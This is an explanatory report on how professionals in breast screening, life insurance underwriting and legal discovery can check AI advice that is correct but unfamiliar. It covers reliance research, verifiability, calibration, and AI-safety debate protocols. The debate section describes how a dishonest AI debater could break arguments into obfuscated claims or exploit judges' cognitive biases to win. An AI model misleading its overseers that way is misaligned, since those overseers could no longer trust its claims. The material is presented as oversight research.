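# Checking AI recommendations that are correct but unfamiliar in medicine, underwriting and legal review

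## What a correct but unfamiliar recommendation is, and why it is hard to check

AI systems advise professionals on individual decisions, such as whether to call a patient back for more tests, how much to charge an applicant for life insurance, or whether a company must hand a document to its opponent in a lawsuit. Usually the advice matches what the professional would have decided anyway. An *unfamiliar recommendation* is advice that a competent professional would not have reached and does not immediately recognise as right. Many unfamiliar recommendations are wrong. Some are right, either because the system responds to a pattern that people in the field have not learned to see or because the professional overlooked something. A professional who rejects them all loses the benefit of the correct ones, but accepting them all would expose patients and clients to the system's mistakes.

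### Three cases

Norway's breast screening programme screens women every two years, and two radiologists independently read each mammogram. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI models on 130,031 old examinations and looked at women whose cancer was found at a later screening. Radiologists had read one woman's mammogram as negative, but a commercial model marked the same spot in both views of the breast and gave it a high risk score in one. Four years after that mammogram, radiologists found a 12 mm invasive tumour at that spot. Two breast radiologists then reviewed the old image, knowing where the tumour would appear, and still classed it as showing nothing there.

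A life insurer sorts applicants into risk classes, which set their premiums. Many insurers now run accelerated underwriting. *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, by the reinsurer RGA, defines this as waiving requirements such as blood and urine samples for some applicants. Suppose a 50-year-old takes blood pressure medication and lost a parent early to heart disease. An underwriter reading that file expects the standard class, but the insurer's model proposes a better class and no medical examination. The model may have weighed the applicant's history correctly, or a blood test might have revealed a condition missing from the file. Both happen. In figures that the Society of Actuaries (2019) gathered from seven insurers, a full review of randomly chosen applications confirmed the expected class in 70% of cases, and gave a better result in 8% and a worse one in 18%.

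The legal example comes from document review, in which lawyers search a company's files for documents that are *responsive*, meaning covered by the other side's request. The law firm Redgrave compared an AI tool with a conventional review team on some 45,000 documents from an opioid archive. According to *Results Are In*, an article by the study's leader, Robert Keeling, on the website of the tool's vendor, a document was responsive only if it contained evidence of compliance with federal requirements, or of their violation or reckless disregard. A mention of opioids or sales was not enough. Under this test, an email about sales visits can look innocuous to a careful lawyer and still be responsive. An expert coded a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing the AI's output. He then reviewed 151 documents that he had coded as not responsive but the AI had flagged, this time with the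 AI's reasons and citations, and changed 10 of them to responsive.

### Right or wrong, familiar or unfamiliar

Advice to a professional can be right or wrong, and familiar or unfamiliar. When it is right and familiar, the professional would have done the same without it. When it is wrong but familiar, it repeats the professional's own error, so the professional does not notice the mistake. Wrong and unfamiliar advice is the machine error that a human reviewer is supposed to catch. The system can help most when its advice is right but unfamiliar, because it supplies something the professional lacked.

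Unfamiliar advice is hard to check because it looks much the same whether it is right or wrong. The Norwegian research group examined both kinds. Its study of later cancers covered 61 women whose mammograms had scored in the top 10% on at least one model both four and two years before diagnosis. Four years before diagnosis, the commercial model had marked the site of the future cancer in 26 of its 43 cases, and a second, in-house model had done so in 27 of 47. The reviewing radiologists classed 89% of these correctly marked images as normal or as showing only non-specific signs that would probably not have led to a recall. A companion study, *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), covered 120 false alarms, which were mammograms that both models had scored in the top 5% but that no cancer followed within six years. Where the reviewers had earlier images for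 comparison, they rated 56 of 60 as negative.

No visible feature reliably separated the future cancers from the false alarms either. Spiculated masses, which are dense areas with spiky edges, help distinguish the two at the time of diagnosis. In the companion study, 29% of the cancers appeared as spiculated masses, and none of the 120 false alarms did. But four years before diagnosis, none of the 61 women had a spiculated mass, and 44 had no visible feature at the cancer site. Among the other 17, the most common feature was calcification alone, which was also the most common feature among the false alarms.

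The samples are small, and the reviewers in each study knew whether cancer had followed. A mark in the right place four years early also does not prove that a recall at the time would have found a cancer. In 17 of the commercial model's 43 cases, the woman developed cancer but the mark was somewhere else, so a tally of risk scores alone would count those cases as successes despite the misplaced marks.

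It is reasonable for a radiologist to dismiss such a mark, because about 93% of examinations flagged at the top-10% threshold are false positives. A radiologist who ignored every flag on a normal-looking image would be right nearly every time, but would miss every early cancer that only the model could find.

### The vocabulary of scoring and reliance

Scoring a recommendation requires a *reference standard*, which is whatever the scorer treats as the right answer, such as a biopsy, a full medical underwriting or an expert panel. *Recall* (sensitivity in medicine) is the share of all truly positive cases that a process finds. *Precision* (positive predictive value in medicine) is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive. Measured against the expert's first coding, the AI tool in the Redgrave study had a recall of 88% and a precision of 29%, while the conventional review had a recall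 of 64% and a precision of 39%.

Cormack and Grossman (2026) dispute those figures in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. They reanalysed the data and objected that the conventional process counted a document only if junior reviewers had also coded it responsive, whereas the AI's output went through no such filter. When they treated both methods the same way, they found no real advantage for the AI. They also point out that recall and precision here depend on one expert's judgments. The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the junior reviewers had accepted.

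A *disagreement case* is one where the professional's own first judgment differs from the AI's recommendation, and an *override* is a decision not to follow that recommendation. *Under-reliance* means rejecting correct AI advice, and *over-reliance* means accepting wrong AI advice. Only disagreement cases provide much evidence of either. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the professional and the AI agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the professional relied on the advice or simply held the same view.

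One source of under-reliance is distrust of algorithms, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had participants forecast real outcomes, such as the success of business school students, and then choose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's, either their own or someone else's. The model forecast better in all five studies. People who had watched it work, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human. Unfamiliar advice may be especially likely to provoke this reaction, because the recipient can mistake a correct recommendation for an error and lose confidence in the system.

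In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, endoscopists examining Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that can lead to cancer, disregarded correct AI indications in nearly 16% of cases. Algorithm aversion may explain this, but that has not been established.

The usual explanation for over-reliance is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Experience gives only limited protection. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The experimenters made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46%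 among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. An error rate that high is artificial, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a clinic.

It is uncertain how far the many general findings on reliance apply to professionals. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found 22 studies that measured over-reliance or under-reliance with objective metrics, and 20 of them used novices.

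### Why agreement with experts is a poor score

How often an AI adviser agrees with good professionals is a poor test of its unfamiliar advice. Suppose experts are right in 95 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A system that corrects their five errors and agrees with them everywhere else is right in all 100 cases and agrees with them in 95. A second system that repeats their five errors and adds five of its own is right in only 90 cases, but it also agrees with them in 95. A third system that copies the experts is right in 95 cases and agrees with them in all 100.

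In general, let *c* be the share of cases in which the AI corrects an expert error and *i* the share in which it introduces a new one. For yes-or-no decisions:

- agreement with experts = 1 − (*c* + *i*)
- accuracy of the AI = accuracy of the experts + (*c* − *i*)

Agreement with experts depends on the sum of corrections and new errors, so no amount of agreement data can show how many of each there are. Accuracy depends on the difference between the two, so measuring it requires a reference standard that does not simply repeat the experts' first judgment.

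The Redgrave re-review shows the same arithmetic on real documents. The published figures imply that the AI flagged about 224 documents in the sample, of which the expert had coded 64 as responsive. After he recoded ten more of them as responsive, the AI's precision rose from 29% to 33%, although its output had not changed. His first coding, which had been treated as perfect, had found 73 of the 83 documents he now considered responsive.

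The legal technology analyst Neil Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* that no second expert checked the first expert's new labels, so nobody knows whether the AI's reasons corrected him or merely persuaded him. Nobody tested whether the AI's reasoning could also have persuaded him to change the labels of documents he had coded as responsive. He kept most of his original labels, which suggests that he did not simply defer to the AI, but this does not show who was right about the ten.

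### How soon the truth arrives, and how clear it is

The three professions differ a great deal in what a better reference standard could be.

| Decision | What could settle it | When | How clear the answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammogram, woman recalled | Further imaging and biopsy | Weeks | Clear about a cancer present now, less so about one that appears later |
| Mammogram, woman not recalled | A cancer found at or between later screenings | Years | Clear that cancer came, less clear that anyone could have found it earlier |
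| Life insurance class | Death claims across many policies | Decades | Each death is certain, but no single death proves a class wrong |
| Responsiveness of a document | No event, only further opinions | Never | Experts differ from one another and from their own earlier calls |

Of the three fields, medicine is the one where recommendations are easiest to check, but biopsy results exist only for patients whom somebody decided to investigate, and following up the rest takes years. Researchers often do not wait that long. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that most judged success by short-term performance on the task. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning, four used patients' clinical outcomes.

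Life insurers may wait thirty years for claims to show whether a model classified an applicant correctly. US accelerated underwriting programmes have existed for a decade, but according to Munich Re's *Accelerated underwriting* they still lack enough mortality data to measure results, so insurers rely on audits. These usually compare the class the programme assigned with the class full underwriting would have assigned. Munich Re's guide for Canadian insurers, *Accelerated Underwriting*, defines *mortality slippage* as the difference between the mortality implied by each class. This comparison works well for catching an undisclosed illness, but badly when a model correctly finds that a group is healthier than traditional underwriting recognises, because every applicant in that group counts as slippage until the claims come in. As RGA's *Hidden Assumptions Behind Insurance Mortality Slippage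 Estimates* explains, reclassifying people does not change how long they live, and different reasonable assumptions about the affected groups can produce materially different estimates.

In legal review, no later event settles whether a document is responsive. A judge may rule on a disputed document, but that ruling is another judgment. Cormack and Grossman collected figures on *overlap*, the number of documents that two assessors both label responsive divided by the number that at least one of them does. Overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.16 to 0.35, and even a single expert who judged the same material twice reached only 0.60 to 0.81. Lawyers can sample documents and ask another expert, but if an AI's label differed from the first expert's, they would still have only opinions to check it against.

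### The human reviewer as the last safeguard

Rules and official guidance commonly rely on people to catch AI errors. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk systems allow effective human oversight, and the US Food and Drug Administration and the World Health Organization recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises Price's observation that regulation by national agencies and oversight by individual hospitals both end up leaving clinicians as the last defence against algorithmic mistakes. Similarly, Rule 26(g) in the US and Practice Direction 57AD in England and Wales require lawyers to make a reasonable check of what they disclose. What counts as reasonable with generative AI is unsettled, and Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) found no authority approving its use to decide which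 documents are responsive.

Toro-Tobon (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, calls it a "fragile assumption" that clinicians can reliably catch a complex system's errors while caring for patients. In one example, an endocrinologist sees a harmless thyroid cyst where the AI flags probable cancer. The endocrinologist can accept the output and risk a needless biopsy, or override it, document why, and be answerable for the delay if the AI was right. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality research, adds that vigilance tends to fade when a system is rarely wrong, so reviewers can become less careful as a system improves. Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop*, describes current human oversight as more "symbolic reassurance" than real protection.

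According to *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), AI systems working alone can outperform people who have access to the same systems on complex medical reasoning tasks. If so, reviewers sometimes reject correct advice along with the errors, or never use it. Such tasks cover only part of clinical practice, but we would expect this result if people check unfamiliar advice against the same judgment it was meant to improve.

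Some critics would fix the reviewer's role rather than abandon it. According to a commentary presented in Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and the practical ability to intervene. Those conditions would help with many ordinary errors. But the Norwegian reviewers had years of experience, the old images and the location of the later tumour, and in most cases they still saw nothing that would have justified a recall.

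## When a recommendation can be checked: the theory

A second look did little for the Norwegian radiologists because recognising the early sign required knowledge they lacked. Other checks depend less on recognition. A professional can test the answer directly, test the reasoning behind it, look up how the system has performed on similar cases, or wait for the outcome.

### Four ways to check advice

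A direct test examines the answer itself. A biopsy shows whether a marked spot contains cancer cells, and a blood test shows whether an applicant who seems healthy on paper has diabetes. The test must give a result before the decision is due and cost less than the mistakes it prevents. Many direct tests can confirm a finding but not rule it out. A biopsy can confirm cancer, but a clean sample from one spot does not show that the rest of the breast is healthy. Similarly, one sentence can make a document responsive, but showing that it is not responsive requires reading all of it.

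Testing the reasoning means examining the grounds for the advice. If an AI tool cites a passage in an email and explains why it meets the legal test, a lawyer can read the passage and consider the explanation. This works if the system gives reasons, the reviewer can judge each of them, and the conclusion follows from them. A reviewer can't test a mammogram risk score this way if it comes without reasons.

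A system's record can help people judge a recommendation even when nobody understands it. If the system was right in 70% of its past disagreements with experts, they have reason to take the next disagreement seriously. Using the record requires enough past cases like the present one with known outcomes, and a system that has not changed since. The record gives only a probability that the recommendation is right, so it cannot settle an individual case.

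Waiting for the outcome can check a recommendation only if the outcome will occur, somebody will record it, and the decision does not prevent it. A patient who starts treatment early because of an AI warning may never fall ill, and the warning will then look like a false alarm. The outcome also comes too late for the case at hand, so it mainly adds to the record for later cases.

### The argument from verifiability

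Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation of AI advice helps with an individual decision only so far as it lets the person verify the answer. An answer is *verifiable* to the extent that a person can confirm it is correct with less effort than finding it would take. Much research has instead tried to show people how a system reached its answer, which Fok and Weld consider the wrong aim for such decisions. They give much less weight to whether an explanation faithfully describes the system's computation. They judge success by *complementary performance*, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone.

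Fok and Weld's main example is an AI that predicts whether a maze has a path from entrance to exit. Without an explanation, a person can check the answer only by solving the maze, so they must either trust it without checking or ignore it. If the AI draws its path, the person can trace it quickly, accept the answer if the path crosses no walls, and solve the maze themselves only if it does. Even a poor adviser can be useful if people can always recognise its correct answers. Fok and Weld imagine such an AI that classifies only 10% of images correctly. Someone who is right 80% of the time alone would accept its correct answers and classify the other images themselves, reaching an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 82%.

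They compare the drawn path to a *certificate* in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require. For *NP-complete* problems, finding a solution probably takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, but checking a proposed solution is quick. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding such a colouring may require trying an enormous number of them, but checking one only requires looking at each link once. The comparison also shows a limit of checking, since an open path proves that the maze has a way out but a blocked path does not prove that it has none.

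Fok and Weld treat verifiability as a spectrum. A path drawn 90% of the way to the exit of a maze would still save most of the work. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, they predict that drawing the shortest path to each would help, but drawing a path only to the recommended exit would not, because the person would still have to find the other two. Questions that the available facts do not settle, such as whether a particular defendant will reoffend, are at the far end of the spectrum, and no explanation can verify an answer to them.

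Many of the explanations researchers have tested show *feature importance*, meaning which inputs most influenced the system's answer. These explanations can lead a person to accept a wrong answer because the reason seems credible. For example, a system may rate a film review positive and highlight real praise, even though the review ends in disappointment. A person may also reject a correct answer because the system gives a bad reason for it. Even someone who avoids both mistakes has to solve the problem from scratch.

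Psychologists who study human groups have a similar idea, called *demonstrability*. As Fok and Weld describe it, one member with the right answer can win over a group if the members share a system of concepts, the information is sufficient, the others know enough to recognise a correct solution, and the member with it is able and willing to demonstrate it. When a recommendation is unfamiliar, the condition that usually fails is the others' ability to recognise that it is correct.

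Their evidence is a table of 29 study-task pairs:

| Did the explanation enable verification? | Did the team beat both the person and the AI? | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 21 |
| No | Yes, but advice without the explanation did so too | 3 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 |

The five successes were a maze task, two kinds of trivia or factual questions, and two sets of multiple-choice questions with interactive explanations. The only clinical task, which was about treating sepsis, was among the failures.

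### How well the argument holds up

The perfect match between verification and success in the table is a reason for caution. Fok and Weld classified published studies whose results they could already see, and they don't report using a rule fixed in advance or independent raters. Some of their classifications are debatable. For example, two studies asked people multiple-choice questions about long texts and supplied written arguments, but Fok and Weld classed only one as enabling verification. The successful study was interactive, which may well explain the difference, but someone who hadn't seen the results might have classified the two differently. The maze predictions are better evidence that the theory has content, because an experiment could prove them wrong.

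A deeper objection is that an explanation can improve a decision without fully verifying the AI's answer. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it improves the decision. They prove that a perfect reasoner who already had the facts of the case and the AI's answer would gain nothing from an explanation computed from them. Explanations help people because people do not extract everything from the facts they have. For example, a note that a model is unreliable for a certain kind of patient does not verify anything about the patient being treated, but it may rightly prompt the doctor to return to their own observations.

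Their medical example shows why proof is unnecessary. A doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. Finding the disease is worth 1, a needless biopsy is worth 0, and leaving the patient alone is worth ε, a number between 0 and 1. The doctor should order the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds ε. Any information that moves the probability across ε improves the decision, even if it doesn't settle the diagnosis.

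The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards for success. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues calculate that highlighting influential words raised people's accuracy by ten percentage points. Fok and Weld list the same experiment as a failure because the people and the AI together did not beat the AI alone. Their spectrum allows for partial checks, which the yes-or-no column in their table cannot record. Explanations that persuade users without helping them verify a recommendation are also a practical danger. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggested that users read the explanations instead of checking the shift plan.

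### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

Under-reliance and over-reliance, as defined earlier, depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and find it unsatisfactory. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files and the AI recommends lending to both. One repays and the other defaults. Judged by outcome, the lender was right to follow the advice for the applicant who repaid and wrong to follow it for the one who defaulted, although the files and the advice were the same.

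*Strategy-graded* reliance is instead judged by whether the person followed the AI when it could be expected to do better than they would. That expectation can be based on the system's past accuracy, the features of the case, or the direction of the advice. For example, an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow because it tends to fail there. By this standard, dismissing an early flag on a normal-looking mammogram can be sensible even if the patient later develops cancer.

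Strategy grading is fairer to the individual professional, but someone still has to work out when the AI does better. That requires outcomes, or another reference standard, from many cases. For unfamiliar advice, the relevant cases are those where the AI and the professional disagree.

### What a disagreement tells the professional

Take 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI is right in 90% of them and the expert in 80%, and their errors are independent, so that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other neither more nor less likely. They disagree when exactly one of them is right:

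- AI right, expert wrong: 0.90 × 0.20 = 18%, or 180 cases
- AI wrong, expert right: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%, or 80 cases

The expert and the AI therefore disagree in 260 of 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 180 of those, or 69%. An expert who knew nothing else should side with the AI when they disagree, but would then be wrong almost a third of the time.

Now add a check that passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones:

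| Disagreement cases | AI right | AI wrong | Share in which the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Check passed | 171 | 24 | 88% |
| Check failed | 9 | 56 | 14% |

An expert who follows the AI when the check passes, and their own judgment when it fails, is right in 947 of the 1,000 cases. That beats both the AI's 900 and the expert's 800, even though the check passes 30% of the wrong answers. The ratio between the pass rates for right and wrong answers, here 95 to 30, determines how much a pass should raise confidence in the AI. Multiplying the odds that the AI is right before the check (180 to 80) by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

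If a check passes right and wrong answers equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. "Does it look plausible to me?" may be such a check for unfamiliar advice, because even correct advice looks odd when it is unfamiliar. Using such a check can do harm. If it passes half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, an expert who follows the AI only after a pass would be right in 850 cases, 50 fewer than by always following the AI.

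Errors are seldom fully independent. An AI that learned from experts' labels may repeat their mistakes, and some cases are hard for both. Let *s* be the share of cases in which the AI and the expert are both wrong. With the same overall accuracies, the AI is right in (0.20 − *s*) / (0.30 − 2*s*) of the disagreements. If errors were independent, *s* would be 2%. If *s* is 8%, they disagree in only 140 of the 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 86% of those. This makes the AI look more trustworthy when they disagree, but a review triggered only by disagreement would miss 80 mistakes among the 860 cases on which they agree, up from 20 among 740 under independence.

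Shared errors also weaken any check that uses a similar system. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three AI judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, because the top judges mostly made the same mistakes.

Overall accuracy can hide how often the AI is wrong when it disagrees with the expert. Adding 9,000 easy cases that both get right raises the AI's accuracy to 99% and the expert's to 98%. The AI is still right in only 69% of their disagreements, which are the only cases where its advice could change the expert's decision.

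The direction of a disagreement can matter even more. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and the AI and the expert are 90% and 80% accurate on sick and healthy patients alike. They still disagree in 260 cases, and the AI is still right in 69% of them. In about 81 of these cases, the AI flags a patient whom the expert would clear, and it is right about only two of them. In the other 179, it clears a patient whom the expert would flag, and it is right about 178. The 69% figure therefore greatly overstates the chance that a flag is right, which is only about 2%. The check described above would raise that chance to 7%, which may justify a cheap scan but not an operation.

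### Calibration and its weakness on rare cases

Many systems attach a probability to their advice. A system is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. If a system is calibrated, a professional can apply its track record to an individual case by reading the stated probability, without searching for similar cases.

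A calibrated confidence figure still needs adjusting once the professional disagrees, because the disagreement is evidence that the figure does not reflect. If the AI is 90% confident and an independent expert who is right 80% of the time reaches the opposite answer, the chance that the AI is right falls to the same 69% as before.

Calibration is also an average. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence. Of these, 900 concern routine cases, and 846 of them are correct. The other 100 concern an unusual type of patient, and 54 of them are correct. In total, 900 answers are correct, so the system is perfectly calibrated at this confidence level, even though 90% is far too high for the unusual patients. Unfamiliar recommendations may well cluster in groups like this.

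The obvious remedy is to test calibration separately for each kind of case, but rare kinds provide too little data. If a system was right in 18 of 20 past cases of a rare type, its true accuracy on that type could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. With 180 right out of 200, the range narrows to about 85% to 93%. A hospital might wait years for 200 such cases, and by then the vendor may have replaced the model.

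Calibration also does not make a system informative. A system that gave every woman the average risk of breast cancer would be calibrated, but it could not distinguish women at high risk from women at low risk. If the reference standard is expert opinion, a calibrated system predicts only how often experts will agree with it.

### Debate and critique between AI systems

When no direct test exists and the record is limited, a reviewer can check only the reasoning, which may be too long or too technical for them to follow. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes using a second AI to look for flaws in it. The two systems take turns making short statements, a human judge picks a winner, and training rewards each system for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

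Suppose an AI labels an email responsive because it shows a manager ignoring a warning about suspicious orders. A critic replies that the warning arrived after the email. The lawyer only has to compare two dates to check this, even if they hadn't spotted the problem themselves. The debate stays short because it follows a single line of argument, with each side challenging the weakest point in the other's case.

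Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to estimate how far this could extend a judge's reach. Let *H* be a judge who can handle only quick checks, and *q* the question:

- The judge alone answers questions that *H*(*q*) can settle.
- With one adviser, the judge accepts if there is some evidence *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) is true. This is the maze with the path drawn in, and it corresponds to the class NP.
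- With an adviser and a critic, the judge accepts if there is an *x* such that *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true for every objection *y*.

If the number of rounds can grow with the size of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, suppose one debater states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and how many are in each half of that range. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and the opponent picks it. After about 30 halvings, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

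Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how little the judge has to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. For a computation of a million steps, the judge needs about 23 bits of information, most of them to identify the disputed step.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in an argument. Real systems cannot always do this, which leads to the *obfuscated arguments problem* that Barnes and Christiano described in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard claims, at least one of them false, so that neither side can find the error even if both know there is one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lists solving this problem as one of the conditions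 for relying on debate.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial answer. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, assigns each part a probability of being true. The prover must then identify a probability that is too high or too low, and say which. If neither system can locate the flaw in an argument, the prover cannot do this, and the estimator wins. An early version of the main theorem contained an error, which the team has since corrected. The method works only for *stable* arguments, whose conclusions still hold when the probabilities of their parts change slightly. It rejects a correct argument if no way of breaking it down is stable. This is cautious, but it means professionals lose some advice that is correct but unfamiliar.

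*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes the condition more concrete. Suppose a claim holds if most papers in a field support it, and an AI reports that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so the AI must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers as supportive. Checking one of the supposedly supportive papers at random therefore has at least a (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 chance of exposing a false report. Sixteen such checks would find one about 99% of the time. But if the AI reports that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single false report could reverse the conclusion, and the critic might have to check all 50. Under the rules Li and colleagues propose, the critic can win by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

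Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can need substantially fewer checks if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking for verdicts without seeing how people reach them. In practice, how easily advice can be checked depends on how it is built. Advice that rests on many pieces of evidence, with no small group of them decisive, can be spot-checked. Advice that depends on three essential facts is fragile, but a reviewer can check all three. Advice with hundreds of parts, any one of which could overturn it, is hard to check.

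Debate may be unnecessary when an argument is robust. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able systems, one of them truthful. They construct proofs in which a single AI commits to its answers before it learns which ones the reviewer will check. If a conclusion would survive errors in up to 5% of the judgments behind it, it can be false only if more than 5% are wrong, in which case about 60 random checks would find at least one error 95% of the time. One of their examples is a long legal contract, which would be too expensive for a person to read in full each time.

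All of these proofs assume that the judge gets the small questions right, or nearly so. Irving and colleagues themselves worried about *belief bias*, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. This bias is especially troublesome for unfamiliar advice, because the wrong answer is often the familiar one. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them. Random mistakes by a judge can average out over several judges, but systematic ones do not. According to theoretical work cited in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), systematic mistakes can let a dishonest debater win. The same theoretical work suggests that a more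 diverse panel of judges might reduce the risk. Judges below some minimum level of ability may also gain nothing from debate, an idea that *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces to work by Irving and Askell.

A single critique is simpler than a full debate and may bring most of the benefit. Based on tests with code and logic problems, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds two conditions: the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must verify the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

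Some disputes never come down to a claim that the judge can verify. Irving and colleagues give the example of a coin toss that nobody reveals, where debate is no use. Two AI systems arguing over a normal-looking mammogram would face a similar problem. They might narrow their dispute to whether a faint texture in the tissue tends to precede cancer, but a radiologist cannot settle that from the image alone, because it takes follow-up records from many women whose mammograms showed the same texture.

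## How professionals respond to correct advice they disagree with

When professionals disagree with an AI and can't immediately check who is right, they still have to decide whether to follow its advice. Researchers study this by asking people to judge a case alone, showing them the AI's advice, and then asking for a final decision. The results vary widely, with doctors accepting about 85% of the correct advice that contradicted them in one experiment and 36% in another.

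### Why researchers record a first judgment

Researchers can measure how AI advice affects a doctor's decision by recording the doctor's judgment before showing the advice. Without that record, they cannot tell whether a doctor who gives the same wrong diagnosis as the AI copied it or made the same mistake unaided. With it, they can count how often doctors who started out wrong reject correct advice (under-reliance) and how often doctors who started out right accept wrong advice (over-reliance).

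*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* shows that physicians can reach the same wrong diagnosis as an AI without relying on it. In simulated consultations, some physicians saw the AI's suggested diagnosis, while for others the AI ran in the background and its suggestion was hidden. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and physicians who did not see it did so in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference was not statistically significant.

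Asking for a first judgment can also change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation first. Many clinical systems show their output before the doctor decides, so experiments that ask for the doctor's opinion first may understate over-reliance in practice. Participants also treat no real patients and usually face little time pressure, and researchers often include far more AI errors than a working system would make.

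### Ear disease: 499 disagreements

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 13 clinicians, from junior residents to professors of ear medicine. Each clinician diagnosed 100 images of the eardrum as showing a perforation, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, they diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with the AI's answer. The AI was right on 95 of the 100 images and gave no explanation or confidence score.

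The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's answer in 499 assessments. They accepted the AI's answer in 395 of these (79.2%) and rejected it in 104. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the answer, but in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it.

| | Professors (3) | Senior residents (5) | Junior residents (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
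| Disagreement cases | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| AI advice accepted | 65.8% | 84.0% | 79.7% |
| Correct after accepting | 96.0% | 96.8% | 95.2% |
| Correct after rejecting | 42.3% | 46.7% | 16.7% |
| Accuracy with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The published counts imply that the AI was right in about 445 of the 499 disagreements. Clinicians rejected about 15% of these correct recommendations and accepted 16 of the roughly 54 wrong ones, or about 30%. Overall, they were right in 83% of the disagreements, and would have been right in about 89% if they had always followed the AI.

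Professors rejected about 22% of the correct advice that contradicted them, while junior residents rejected 15% to 18% and senior residents 6% to 10%. But professors also accepted only two of 14 or 15 wrong recommendations. They seem to have been harder to persuade whether the advice was right or wrong, although three people are too few to generalise from. The senior residents started almost 14 percentage points behind the professors but finished ahead of them.

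Professors abandoned 15 correct diagnoses. Yi and colleagues suspect that the AI misled some of them into changing "neither" to a disease, but in at least 13 of the 15 cases the AI had also given the correct diagnosis. A more likely explanation is that doctors do not always read the same image the same way twice, which may also account for some of the apparent acceptances of AI advice. Because everyone worked without the AI first, anything they learned in the three months between sessions would make the AI look more helpful than it was.

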